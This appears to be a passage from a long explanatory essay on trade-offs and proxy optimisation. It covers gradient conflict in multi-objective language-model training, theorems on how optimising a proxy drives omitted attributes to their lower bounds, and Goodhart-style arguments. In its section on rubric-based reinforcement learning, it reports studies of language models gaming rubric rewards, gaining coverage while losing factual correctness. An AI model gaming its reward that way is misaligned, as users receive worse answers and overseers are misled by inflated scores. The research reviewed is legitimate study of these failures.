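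In reply, *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stricter test that swaps traits only between the closest relatives. Two triangles passed it. *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015) had found one of them by plotting body mass against lifespan for 2,105 species of warm-blooded animals (*P* = 0.024). The other describes the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid (*P* = 0.012). Only five ammonite genera survived one mass extinction and only two survived another, but each time the ammonites evolved to fill the same triangle again.

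Shared ancestry alone is unlikely to explain the ammonites' return, although limits on how a shell can grow might. This retest did not include the finches, ants or bats, so the evidence for their triangles is weaker than the original *P*-values suggest. Even a real triangle is only indirect evidence of a trade-off, because it shows which bodies exist, not how well they perform.

### What gradient conflict means

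Machine learning researchers can measure trade-offs more directly. Training adjusts a neural network's *parameters*, often billions of numbers, in small steps. When several objectives share parameters, each objective has its own gradient, and researchers usually say that two gradients *conflict* if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The best small step for one objective then makes the other worse. Conflict is a much weaker condition than the one at the frontier, where the weighted gradients cancel. At 120 degrees the gradients conflict, but a small step in a random direction still has a one in six chance of improving both objectives.

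The early methods for dealing with conflict relied on that gap. In 2018 Sener and Koltun applied multiple-gradient descent, which follows the shortest weighted average of the gradients, to networks that learn several tasks. In 2020 Yu and colleagues introduced *gradient surgery*, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, give the formula for two conflicting gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂:

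*g*₁ − (*g*₁·*g*₂ / |*g*₂|²) *g*₂  and  *g*₂ − (*g*₁·*g*₂ / |*g*₁|²) *g*₁.

Gradient surgery removes from each objective's gradient the part that opposes the other gradient. The optimiser then adds the two results and steps in that direction. If the original gradients are 120 degrees apart, with lengths 1 and 4, adding them without surgery gives a step that worsens the first objective at a rate of 1 and improves the second at a rate of 14. With surgery, the step improves the first at a rate of 0.75 and the second at a rate of 12. Someone who used only the simple sum might conclude that the first objective had to get worse.

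*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adapts a later relative of these methods to language models.

### Conflict during training and in larger models

Most of a language model's abilities come from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) pretrained one model with a billion parameters on six languages and another with 750 million on six kinds of English text. The gradients for different languages rarely had a cosine below −0.1, and the cosines for the English texts were mostly positive. Gradient surgery therefore had little to correct and performed about as well as ordinary training. The cosines started high and fell during training, but not far enough to put the tasks in serious conflict. This fall would be expected if the models first learned what all the texts have in common.

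Small models have less room for several tasks. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain this with a simplified network that can hold only a fixed number of features. Training keeps the features with the highest *utility*, which is a task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. If 85% of the examples come from a common task and 15% from a rare one, and each task has features worth 1, 1/4 and 1/9, the utilities are:

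| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Rare task | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A network with room for two features uses both for the common task. It could learn the rare task only by giving up a more useful feature, so the two tasks compete for space. A network with room for three features can also learn the rare task's first feature without getting worse at the common task.

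Huang and colleagues then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, mixing an artificial comparison task into the ordinary text. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction the task needed averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with a billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero. The small model kept overwriting what it had just learned about the task, while the large one could keep it until the next examples arrived.

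Conflict also depends on which parts of a network the tasks share. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) studied networks that send each task to a few specialised modules, called *experts*. Most of the conflict arose in experts that several tasks used, and it fell as the tasks shared fewer experts. Making a network larger may help less when there are many tasks. According to *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026), the chance that an update opposes none of the tasks rises only gradually with the number of parameters, and conflicts become harder to resolve as tasks are added.

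### Language models trained for several rewards

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to make a model's answers score well on several rewards. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored by another model. The average cosine between the two gradients was positive for most of the training. Adding the gradients produced final scores of 5.19 for helpfulness and 6.70 for harmlessness. Fang and colleagues' method, which also stops the larger gradient from dominating when the two agree, reached 5.59 and 6.90. It improved both scores with the same model and rewards, so adding the gradients had not reached the frontier.

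The conflicts appeared late in training, and only in the versions of the method that reached the highest rewards. This matches the prediction that objectives start to conflict as the joint gains run out. But the result comes from one pair of rewards and one model size, and even in the best version only 6.5% of updates on average needed correction.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues rewarded a model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Compared with the original model, their method raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, to 66.7%, and shortened the average answer by 19%, to 2,554 tokens. Three rival methods produced shorter answers, in one case averaging 1,392 tokens, but their accuracy was only 59% to 61%. A choice between accuracy and brevity therefore remained, even though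 Fang's method had improved both.

Other studies report far more conflict. *CORD* (2026) combined reinforcement learning with *distillation*, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, and found opposed gradients in 48.2% of 2,741 batches. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports a conflict ratio that stayed close to 0.5 when a model learned from both example answers and rewards, and calls the conflict persistent. But chance alone would produce a ratio of one half, because two unrelated directions are more than 90 degrees apart half the time. The training method also affects the angle between gradients. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, learning from examples leaves a shared component in every task's gradient, and reinforcement learning cancels it.

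The angle between two objectives' gradients also doesn't reliably predict how training on one will affect the score on the other. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on one objective and then on another. Scores on the earlier objective fell when the pair was helpfulness and harmlessness, but both scores rose when the pair was two compatible measures of quality. The gradients were nearly at right angles in both cases.

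Comparing the rewards themselves may be more informative. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) checked how often two reward models ranked the same pair of responses in the same order. In dialogue they systematically disagreed, and improving one score usually lowered the other. In summarisation they agreed about half the time, as unrelated scores would, and there was little trade-off. Similarly, far fewer of the 1,000 random options were undominated when the two scores were independent than when they shared a budget.

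### Poor methods, small models or real limits

Many of these results support the rival view that most measured trade-offs come from weak training methods or small models and will vanish as both improve. Fang and colleagues improved both rewards by changing only the training method. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) improved the rewards for both sentiment and length in a much smaller model, compared with training on a fixed weighted sum, again by changing only the method. Huang and colleagues removed a conflict by adding parameters.

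Other evidence suggests that some trade-offs persist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews work in which better methods reduced the *safety tax*, the loss of general ability that can follow safety training, but left a slight drawback. In *aiXamine* (2026), the benefit of size levelled off at about 4 billion parameters, and the training method affected the balance between safety and usefulness more than size did. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) found that over 30% of one model's responses to safety prompts got the lowest score for helpfulness. Drawing 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 did not raise the safety-helpfulness ceiling. The paper attributes this to an imbalance in the model's learned preferences, which better training might correct.

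To tell whether a trade-off is real or the earlier result was inside the frontier, researchers would have to hold the model, data and computing power fixed while varying the training method and the weight on each reward. Any method that raises both scores would prove that the earlier result was inside the frontier. If many methods fail to raise both, the trade-off is more likely to be real for a model of that size.

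They would then have to repeat the comparison with larger models, and higher scores on both goals would not be enough to show that the trade-off had gone. Suppose a small model can score 80 for helpfulness and 60 for safety, or 60 and 80, while a larger model can at best score 95 and 85, or 85 and 95. The larger model's frontier is farther out, but raising its safety from 85 to 95 still lowers its helpfulness from 95 to 85. The trade-off has vanished only if one model can score 95 on both.

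Making a model larger seems most likely to ease a trade-off when the objectives concern different inputs. A model with room for both French and German can learn one without getting worse at the other, because no sentence has to be in both languages. Two rewards for the same answer are harder to reconcile. If one favours detailed instructions for making a poison and the other favours a refusal, extra parameters don't produce an answer that is best for both. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) proposes counting, before training, how often two objectives favour different responses, and tests whether this predicts which pairs will trade off. The count can overstate the conflict, since a response outside the data might satisfy both objectives.

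Biologists can make a similar distinction by experiment. Extra food may let a bird lay more eggs and live longer, but it won't give a finch a beak that is long and thin enough to probe flowers and also thick enough to crush large seeds. Shoval and colleagues suggest measuring performance directly. A mutant that did better at every task than the existing forms would show that those forms were not on the frontier. Experimenters could also start with a mutant that does worse at every task, let it evolve in conditions that require all the tasks, and see whether its descendants move back towards the predicted line or triangle.

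## What happens to attributes that an objective leaves out

Researchers can measure trade-offs only between attributes that someone has scored, but an optimiser also changes attributes that its objective leaves out. In a short online comment, *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell summarised the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and compared it to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

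Russell's remark doesn't specify when "often" becomes "always", or which extreme the variables go to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answered both questions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model in which a person can change the world only through a robot, their word for any AI agent.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds

The person in the model cares about several *attributes* of the world. Each is a number, and the person's *value* for a state of the world rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Listing everything they care about would be too hard, so they give the robot a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for their real values. The proxy includes some of the attributes and rises with each of them, and the rest are called *omitted attributes*.

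Every state uses some amount of resources, which can't exceed a fixed limit. Raising any attribute uses more, so all the attributes draw on the same supply. Each attribute also has a *lower bound*, the lowest level to which it can fall. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states by a route the model doesn't specify, and brings the proxy as close as possible to its maximum.

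Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles on one state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose the robot has stopped while some omitted attribute, such as the well-being of a community, is still above its bound. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some of the shared resources and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on it. Since resource use changes smoothly with the attributes, the robot can then raise an attribute that the proxy includes by some small amount without exceeding the limit. This raises the proxy, so the robot would not have stopped at the original state.

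When A chose the best of 1,000 options and ignored B's scores, B still got an average option. The omitted attributes do much worse. The robot is as indifferent to them as A was to B's scores, yet they end up as low as an enemy would have set them. A gained nothing by choosing an option that was bad for B, but here every cut in an omitted attribute lets the robot increase something the proxy includes.

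The theorem depends on the assumption that increasing any attribute leaves fewer resources for the others. If paperclips need only steel and bridges need only timber, giving up a bridge frees nothing for paperclips, so a robot that maximises paperclips can leave the bridges alone. The assumption also fails if an omitted attribute supports one that the objective includes. If miserable users leave a website, it loses the advertising revenue they bring, so lowering their well-being doesn't make room for more revenue.

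### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses which posts to show people. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The value they get from the system is the sum of these four attributes. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

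Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6. The squares add up to 80, so some capacity is unused. The table shows what happens when the system uses this capacity first and then takes equally from the two omitted attributes.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Designers' value |
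|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system reaches the frontier in the second row. Until then, revenue and engagement grow without any loss of diversity or well-being, but afterwards they can grow only at the expense of the other two. Someone might care only about diversity and well-being, a goal unrelated in content to the proxy. Their total stays at 12 until the system reaches the frontier, then falls to zero.

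The designers' value peaks a little later, because they also want revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value it adds per unit of resource. When the limit is on the sum of the attributes' squares, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the frontier this is about 0.13 for revenue and 0.08 for diversity, so the designers still benefit when the system shifts resources from diversity to revenue. Once all four attributes are at 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers get the best possible result.

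The system keeps optimising as long as the proxy can rise. When revenue and engagement are both at 7, the omitted attributes fall seven times as fast as the proxy rises. The last 0.14 of the proxy uses up the last two units of diversity and well-being. The frontier is a quarter circle, like the one for the two parties who shared steel. The designers would have stopped partway along it, but the system goes to the end because its objective gives no weight to diversity or well-being.

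Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time value eventually fell below its starting level. The outcome depends on how many attributes the proxy includes. If the designers could measure three of the four attributes and told the system to maximise their sum, each of the three would end at 5.77, for a total of 17.32. That is less than the best possible total but more than the 16 they started with. If they could measure only one, the total would be 10.

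The order of events in the table is an assumption. Nothing in the model prevents the robot from cutting diversity at the start, while there is still attention to spare. At worst, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, it could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. A fall in an omitted attribute becomes unavoidable at the frontier, but the optimiser can cause one earlier, so a fall doesn't show that the joint gains have run out.

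### When the loss has no limit

In the recommendation example, the designers lose at most 1.86 compared with where they started. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which a loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of value *u*, the set of all states that are worth at least *u* and within the resource limit, ignoring the lower bounds, must be *compact*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every *u* and every proxy that omits an attribute, fully optimising the proxy brings value down to *u* or below when the lower bound of some omitted attribute is low enough.

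A set of this kind is compact if it includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If the set is compact, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches states that either require too many resources or are worth less than *u*.

The proof that compactness leads to the loss resembles the proof of Theorem 1. If the set of states worth *u* or more is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, as long as the lower bound permits. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth *u* or more, so a robot that pursues the highest score must end up with states worth less than *u*. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a route for the robot along which value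 keeps returning to *u* or above, however far the optimisation goes.

The recommendation example can't produce an unlimited loss, because the square of a negative number is positive. Pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the model, gives an example that works better for this purpose. It has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Value is *x* + *y*, the resource limit is

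2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20,

and the proxy is happiness alone. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with both at 3, for a value of 6. The result then depends on how far beauty can fall:

| Lower bound on beauty | Final happiness | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Each unit of beauty that the optimiser removes frees half as much for happiness as the one before, and happiness can never exceed 4.32. Moving the lower bound on beauty from 0 to −100 raises happiness by only 0.07 and lowers beauty by 100. Anyone who valued beauty even slightly would refuse this trade, but a proxy that omits beauty measures only the gain in happiness.

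Without compactness, full optimisation of a proxy can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, value is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Moving a unit from *x* to *y* always raises value by 1, so maximising the proxy also maximises value, wherever the lower bounds are. Diminishing returns would usually rule this out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set is compact if value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, cost always rises at some minimum rate, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

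### Two objections to the compactness condition

Neth accepts the mathematics but doubts that compactness explains when proxies fail. One objection is that the theorem applies only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2 instead of 3, and beauty can't fall below zero. Optimising the proxy then raises value from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds both here and when they start at 3, where value falls from 6 to 4.25, so it doesn't determine whether people end up better or worse off than they are now.

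The other objection is that compactness excludes every value function that has a lower bound. If no state can be worth less than zero, the set for *u* = 0 contains every state that the resource limit allows. That set is unbounded, and so not compact, because the resource limit alone never stops an attribute from being lower. Yet a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

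Neth's example replaces *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^(−(*x* + *y*))), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state in the same order. With both attributes starting at 3, value starts at 0.998. It ends at 0.986 if beauty can fall to zero, and at 0.003 if beauty can fall to −10. The optimiser reaches the same states as before, and they are still worse than the starting point, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

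This leaves the theorem correct, since it concerns unlimited losses, which a value function with a worst level can't have. But it weakens the theorem as an argument about people and AI, because whether a loss is unlimited depends on the scale someone uses for value, not only on how they rank states.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that avoid both problems, and illustrates them with a university department that measures its research by counting publications. At first the count and the quality of the research rise together. But the staff have limited time, and the count omits how significant and original their papers are. Eventually they publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

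*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where value is as high as possible, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. For the department, this means that the best research has some significance or originality. By Theorem 1, maximising the publication count puts every omitted attribute at its lower bound, so it can't produce the best research. Neth supports the condition by comparing attributes to parties who bargain over a fixed supply of resources. A good bargain would probably leave something for at least one of the parties that the proxy doesn't represent.

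The condition is weak, because an outcome can fall short of the best possible and still be better than today's. It holds in the happiness and beauty example even when both start at 2 and people gain from the optimisation. A stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than today's. The department meets this condition if its papers now have some significance and no number of worthless papers would make up for losing that significance. Theorem 1 then implies that maximising the paper count eventually leaves the department worse off than it is now.

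Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. The scale of value therefore doesn't affect either condition, and both give the same result for *x* + *y* as for the version that runs from 0 to 1.

Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss, but the recommendation system shows that it is not necessary. With well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77, the designers' value is 17.32, above the original 16. The same is true for diversity, so Actual Balance fails. The designers still end up worse off, at 14.14, because the system reduces both diversity and well-being to zero. A weaker condition covers this case by requiring only that every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their lower bounds is worse than today. This condition is necessary and sufficient for every proxy that includes only revenue and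 engagement to leave the designers worse off.

Neth's version is easier to apply because one indispensable attribute is enough to show harm. If an objective omits the oxygen in the air, and an optimiser can remove it all, we don't need to examine the other attributes to know that people would be worse off. However, a department whose papers are already worthless has little to lose by making the number of papers its objective.

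Neth also measures the failure in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best feasible value minus the value the proxy produces. *Actual proxy loss* is today's value minus the value the proxy produces. For the recommendation system, the ideal loss is 5.86 and the actual loss is 1.86. When happiness and beauty both start at 2, the ideal loss is 2.40 and the actual loss is −0.25, which is a gain. Finding out what people really value and optimising for that is worthwhile if the effort takes away less value than the ideal loss.

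All these results describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there. A department might benefit from counting papers for years before the count becomes misleading. Predicting when that happens would require assumptions about the path optimisation takes, which are deliberately left out of the model.

### Past correlation is no protection

People often choose a proxy because it has correlated with what they care about. Schools use test scores to judge education, and governments use national income to judge welfare. Neth points out that Theorem 1 covers this case too, because it requires only that the *proxy* rises with the attributes it includes. The person's own value may depend on none of them. In the school example, education is an omitted attribute. If it competes with test scores for the same hours, full optimisation of the scores will drive education to its lower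 bound, however closely the two were correlated before.

When some of the egg-laying birds gather much more food than others, a large number of eggs can be a sign that a bird is in good condition. But a feeding policy that maximised eggs from a fixed amount of food would leave none for upkeep. The correlation would then disappear, and a breeder who still judged condition by the number of eggs could be misled.

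A proxy can also include every attribute people care about but give them the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues analyse this case separately.

### Language models trained on checklists

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what can happen to qualities that a reward barely covers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using rewards based on *rubrics*, checklists of criteria written for each question. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria for what an answer should contain carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for verified correctness and for things to avoid carried only 8.6%.

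Three frontier models then compared the medical answers of a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the prompts when judging by the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

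Some of these losses look like the trade-off in the model. Covering more points makes an answer longer, so completeness and conciseness compete directly. The fall in correctness is harder to explain this way because extra claims don't have to be false, though the trained model made more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as correlational, and they haven't yet tested rubrics that give more weight to errors.

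*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests that some losses of this kind are avoidable. After a model was trained on a weighted sum of criteria, its answers covered more of the required points but were less appropriate than the untrained model's. The researchers measured appropriateness with physicians' criteria that they had kept out of the training. They then grouped the training criteria into dimensions that an answer had to satisfy together, which raised appropriateness without reducing coverage. The model trained on the weighted sum had therefore not reached the frontier between the two.

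The neglected qualities did not fall as far as they could in either experiment. One reason is that training stops long before it has fully optimised the reward. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) offers another, adapted from a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about employees who neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang's agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide, and it responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designers want. With diminishing returns, it puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation misses, but it abandons a quality altogether only if even the first unit of effort there would bring too small a return. The agent in Theorem 1, by contrast, has no concern for what its designers want, so nothing stops the neglected qualities from falling to the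 lower bound.

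## How much the other side loses

Two parties can also care about all the same things but weight them differently. Each then loses something when the other chooses, and the size of the loss depends on how much their weights differ and on the shape of the frontier.

### Three frontiers for one budget

Ada and Ben sit on a town council that can spend a fixed budget on trams and cycle paths. Let *a* be the benefit from trams and *b* the benefit from cycle paths, each scaled so that spending the whole budget on it gives 1. Ada values 2*a* + *b* and Ben values *a* + 2*b*.

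If benefits are proportional to spending, the frontier is the straight line *a* + *b* = 1. Ben would spend everything on cycle paths, which is worth 1 to Ada. She would spend everything on trams, which is worth 2 to her, so Ben's choice gives her half of her best outcome.

Now suppose both projects have diminishing returns, because planners build the busiest routes first. A share *s* of the budget yields a benefit of √*s*, so *a*² + *b*² = 1 and the frontier is a quarter circle that bends outwards. Ben would spend a fifth of the budget on trams, which gives *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.89. This is worth 1.79 to Ada, which is 80% of her maximum of 2.24.

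Returns can also increase with spending. A tram network with half its stops connects only about a quarter as many pairs of places as the full network. If a share *s* of the budget yields *s*² of the full benefit, the frontier bends inwards. Splitting the budget evenly then yields a quarter of each benefit, which is worth 0.75 to each councillor. If they instead toss a coin between all trams and all cycle paths, each can expect 1.5, twice as much. The table gives each councillor's result as a share of their best.

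| Frontier | The other councillor chooses | Even split | Coin toss between their favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bends outwards | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Straight | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Bends inwards | 50% | 38% | 75% |

The Waiter's Pad's *Compromise or Coin Flip?* (2021) quotes Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's test for these shapes, which is to ask whether you would rather have a compromise between A and B or a coin flip between them. His example of preferring the coin flip is war, where an army does better to fight in one of two places than to split itself between them. His interviewer, Julia Galef, added another example of a bad compromise, taking only two thirds of a course of antibiotics.

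The weights matter as much as the shape. Suppose each councillor weighs their favourite *w* times as heavily as the other project. When one chooses, the other gets 1/*w* of their best on the straight frontier and 2*w*/(*w*² + 1) on the quarter circle:

| *w* | Straight frontier | Quarter circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |

On the quarter circle, a small disagreement causes almost no loss. On the straight frontier, even the smallest disagreement leads Ada and Ben to choose opposite ends, though neither loses much when their weights are nearly equal. As *w* grows, both shares approach zero. The workshop owners are at that limit, because the clip-maker gets nothing from a month in which all the steel becomes bridges, whatever the frontier's shape. For parties like them, the shape affects only how much each can get from a compromise. An even split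 gives each of them 71% of their best on the quarter circle, 50% on the straight line and 25% on the inward curve.

All these percentages take a town with no trams or cycle paths as zero, rather than what each side has today. If growth had moved the frontier out a thousandfold, a side with half of its best possible outcome could have far more than it has now.

### A robot that is 50.1% sure

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) examines a single agent that is unsure which of two goals is right. The title refers to *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. The agent is a robot that can stand on a left square, a right square or a square between them. One goal awards a point for every turn on the left square, and the other awards a point for every turn on the right. The robot gives the left goal a probability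 of 50.1% and can't learn any more about which is correct.

The robot maximises its expected points by going left and staying there for ever. The right goal gets no points, although it was almost as likely. The probabilities act as weights, and the frontier is straight because a turn on one square can't be spent on the other. On a quarter-circle frontier, the same probabilities would give the left goal 0.709 and the right goal 0.706.

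Armstrong argues that the robot's policy is less unfair than it looks. Before anyone knows which goal is more likely, a supporter of either one would accept the rule "pursue the more likely goal", because it offers an even chance of getting everything, while walking back and forth would waste turns on the middle square. The supporter of the right-hand goal objects only after hearing the probabilities.

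The result changes if the goals have even slightly diminishing returns. Suppose that after *n* turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log *n* + 1), which is 0.30 after ten turns and 0.07 after a million. Armstrong finds that if the robot also discounts later turns, its best policy is to return to both squares infinitely often, as long as each goal has a probability above zero, however small.

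Armstrong thinks people fear extreme optimisation because they sense that their own values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. More generally, if two small changes to the world cancel out in value, Armstrong expects that making each a million times larger would usually leave the world much worse.

An option that partly serves both goals also bends the frontier outwards. If the robot can reach a square worth 0.7 to the left goal and 0.5 to the right goal, it goes there, because the expected score is 0.60 instead of 0.501. If it can instead reach a square worth 1.5 to the left goal and −0.1 to the right goal, it goes there, even though the right goal's score becomes negative. Armstrong expects extreme outcomes more often when goals are antagonistic than when independent goals compete for resources. Two goals are antagonistic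 if, for example, one person wants as many happy lives as possible and another wants above all to prevent suffering.

In the comments, Rohin Shah stressed that the conclusion depends heavily on the robot's inability to learn. An agent that can find out which goal is right should almost always do so before committing to one.

### When exceptional options are common

The council could divide its budget as finely as it liked. When people choose from a list of separate options instead, the frontier's shape depends on how the options' scores are distributed. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, a forum post, gives the example of a list of projects to help wild animals, each scored for popularity and effectiveness. If both scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the frontier bends outwards and some projects do well on both. If both follow a *lognormal* distribution, in which a few scores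 are many times higher than the typical one, the frontier bends inwards, and the post recommends choosing a project that excels at one thing. If one score is normally distributed and the other lognormally, the frontier is almost straight.

The bell curve favours balance because each further step up is much rarer than the one before. As *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out, among results at least four standard deviations above the average, fewer than one in 100 reach five. Options that score three standard deviations above average on both goals are therefore about 8,100 times as common as options that score six on one and zero on the other, although the totals are equal. In a standard lognormal distribution, by contrast, where the middle score is 1, options near 19 and 1 are about 14 times as common as options near 10 and 10.

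The post assumes that popularity can't be converted into effectiveness. One reader replied that anyone who plots both on a chart has already chosen a scale for comparing them. Stretching an axis evenly can't turn an inward bend into an outward one, but the reader also noted that a person's utility might not rise in proportion to the scores. If utility depends on the logarithm of each score, the lognormal scores become normal and the frontier bends outwards again. Fat tails therefore discourage compromise only for people whose returns diminish more slowly than that.

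Another comment suggested that an inward bend can appear because other people have already taken the projects that do well on both counts. The remaining projects would then offer few good compromises, even if the original options had included some.

Going to an extreme also requires knowing which options are exceptional. In another discussion of *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, a reader comparing biological risk projects doubted that anyone could tell the 70th percentile from the 99th. Someone aiming for the top of one scale might then end up with a project that is mediocre on that scale and irrelevant on the other. People who can fund several projects can split their money between the best on each scale, which the post calls a barbell strategy, and get a guaranteed mixture instead of the coin toss.

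### An objective that leaves nothing out

Ben's objective includes trams, yet he builds none on the straight frontier, so an attribute can fall to its lower bound even when the objective includes it. Cross and colleagues call an objective a *tradeoff proxy* if it rises with every attribute that people value but may trade these attributes off at different rates than people do. Their Theorem 6.1 states that, when the feasible set is bounded, unlimited optimisation of some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring human value down to a given level or below if and only if human value is that low at some point on the frontier. The worst point on the frontier therefore limits how much value can be lost.

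Value can't end up below that limit, because an objective that rises with every attribute is always highest at the frontier. To show that an optimiser can reach the limit, Cross and colleagues choose any frontier point and construct a proxy whose only maximum is there. This is possible because no other feasible outcome is at least as good as that point on every attribute, so a contour of the proxy can touch the feasible set there and nowhere else.

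On the quarter circle, for example, the objective *b* + *a*²/4 rises with both benefits but is highest when *a* is zero. Maximising it leaves Ada with 45% of her best, compared with 80% under Ben's objective. No objective that rises with both benefits could leave her with less.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its developers have trained it to care about the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients cost more, so raising satisfaction means serving fewer meals. One possible objective increases with both, yet it leads the agent to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

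The feasible set can also prevent any loss. When the clip-maker had steel and the bridge-maker had timber, the frontier was a single point, so optimising any objective that rose with both products would have led there. At the other extreme, a tradeoff proxy can reduce value to the lowest feasible level only if some outcome neither dominates nor is dominated by any other. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Cross and colleagues consider both kinds of feasible set possible but unnatural.

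Other theorems concern objectives that match human values almost everywhere. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. If the agent's objective agrees about the first three settings but scores the crash at 1, the agent will cause the crash. For any finite list of states, one such error is enough to lead to the worst state if people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally. If some states are perfect and people's values take at least three levels, the same result requires the objective to be wrong about every perfect state too. When states vary continuously, the objective can have a narrow spike at the worst state, so even a very strict limit on how often and how far it disagrees with human values in a test doesn't rule out this result.

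Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how probable each objective is. They describe the spike as unnatural and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values.

Close agreement about *every* feasible outcome does limit the loss. If Ada's and Ben's scores for each feasible outcome never differ by more than *ε*, Ben's favourite is worth at most 2*ε* less to Ada than her own, because his score can be at most *ε* above hers for his favourite and at most *ε* below hers for her favourite. A large loss therefore requires a large disagreement about at least one outcome that an optimiser can reach, though the two may agree about everything they have seen so far.

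### Small differences between people

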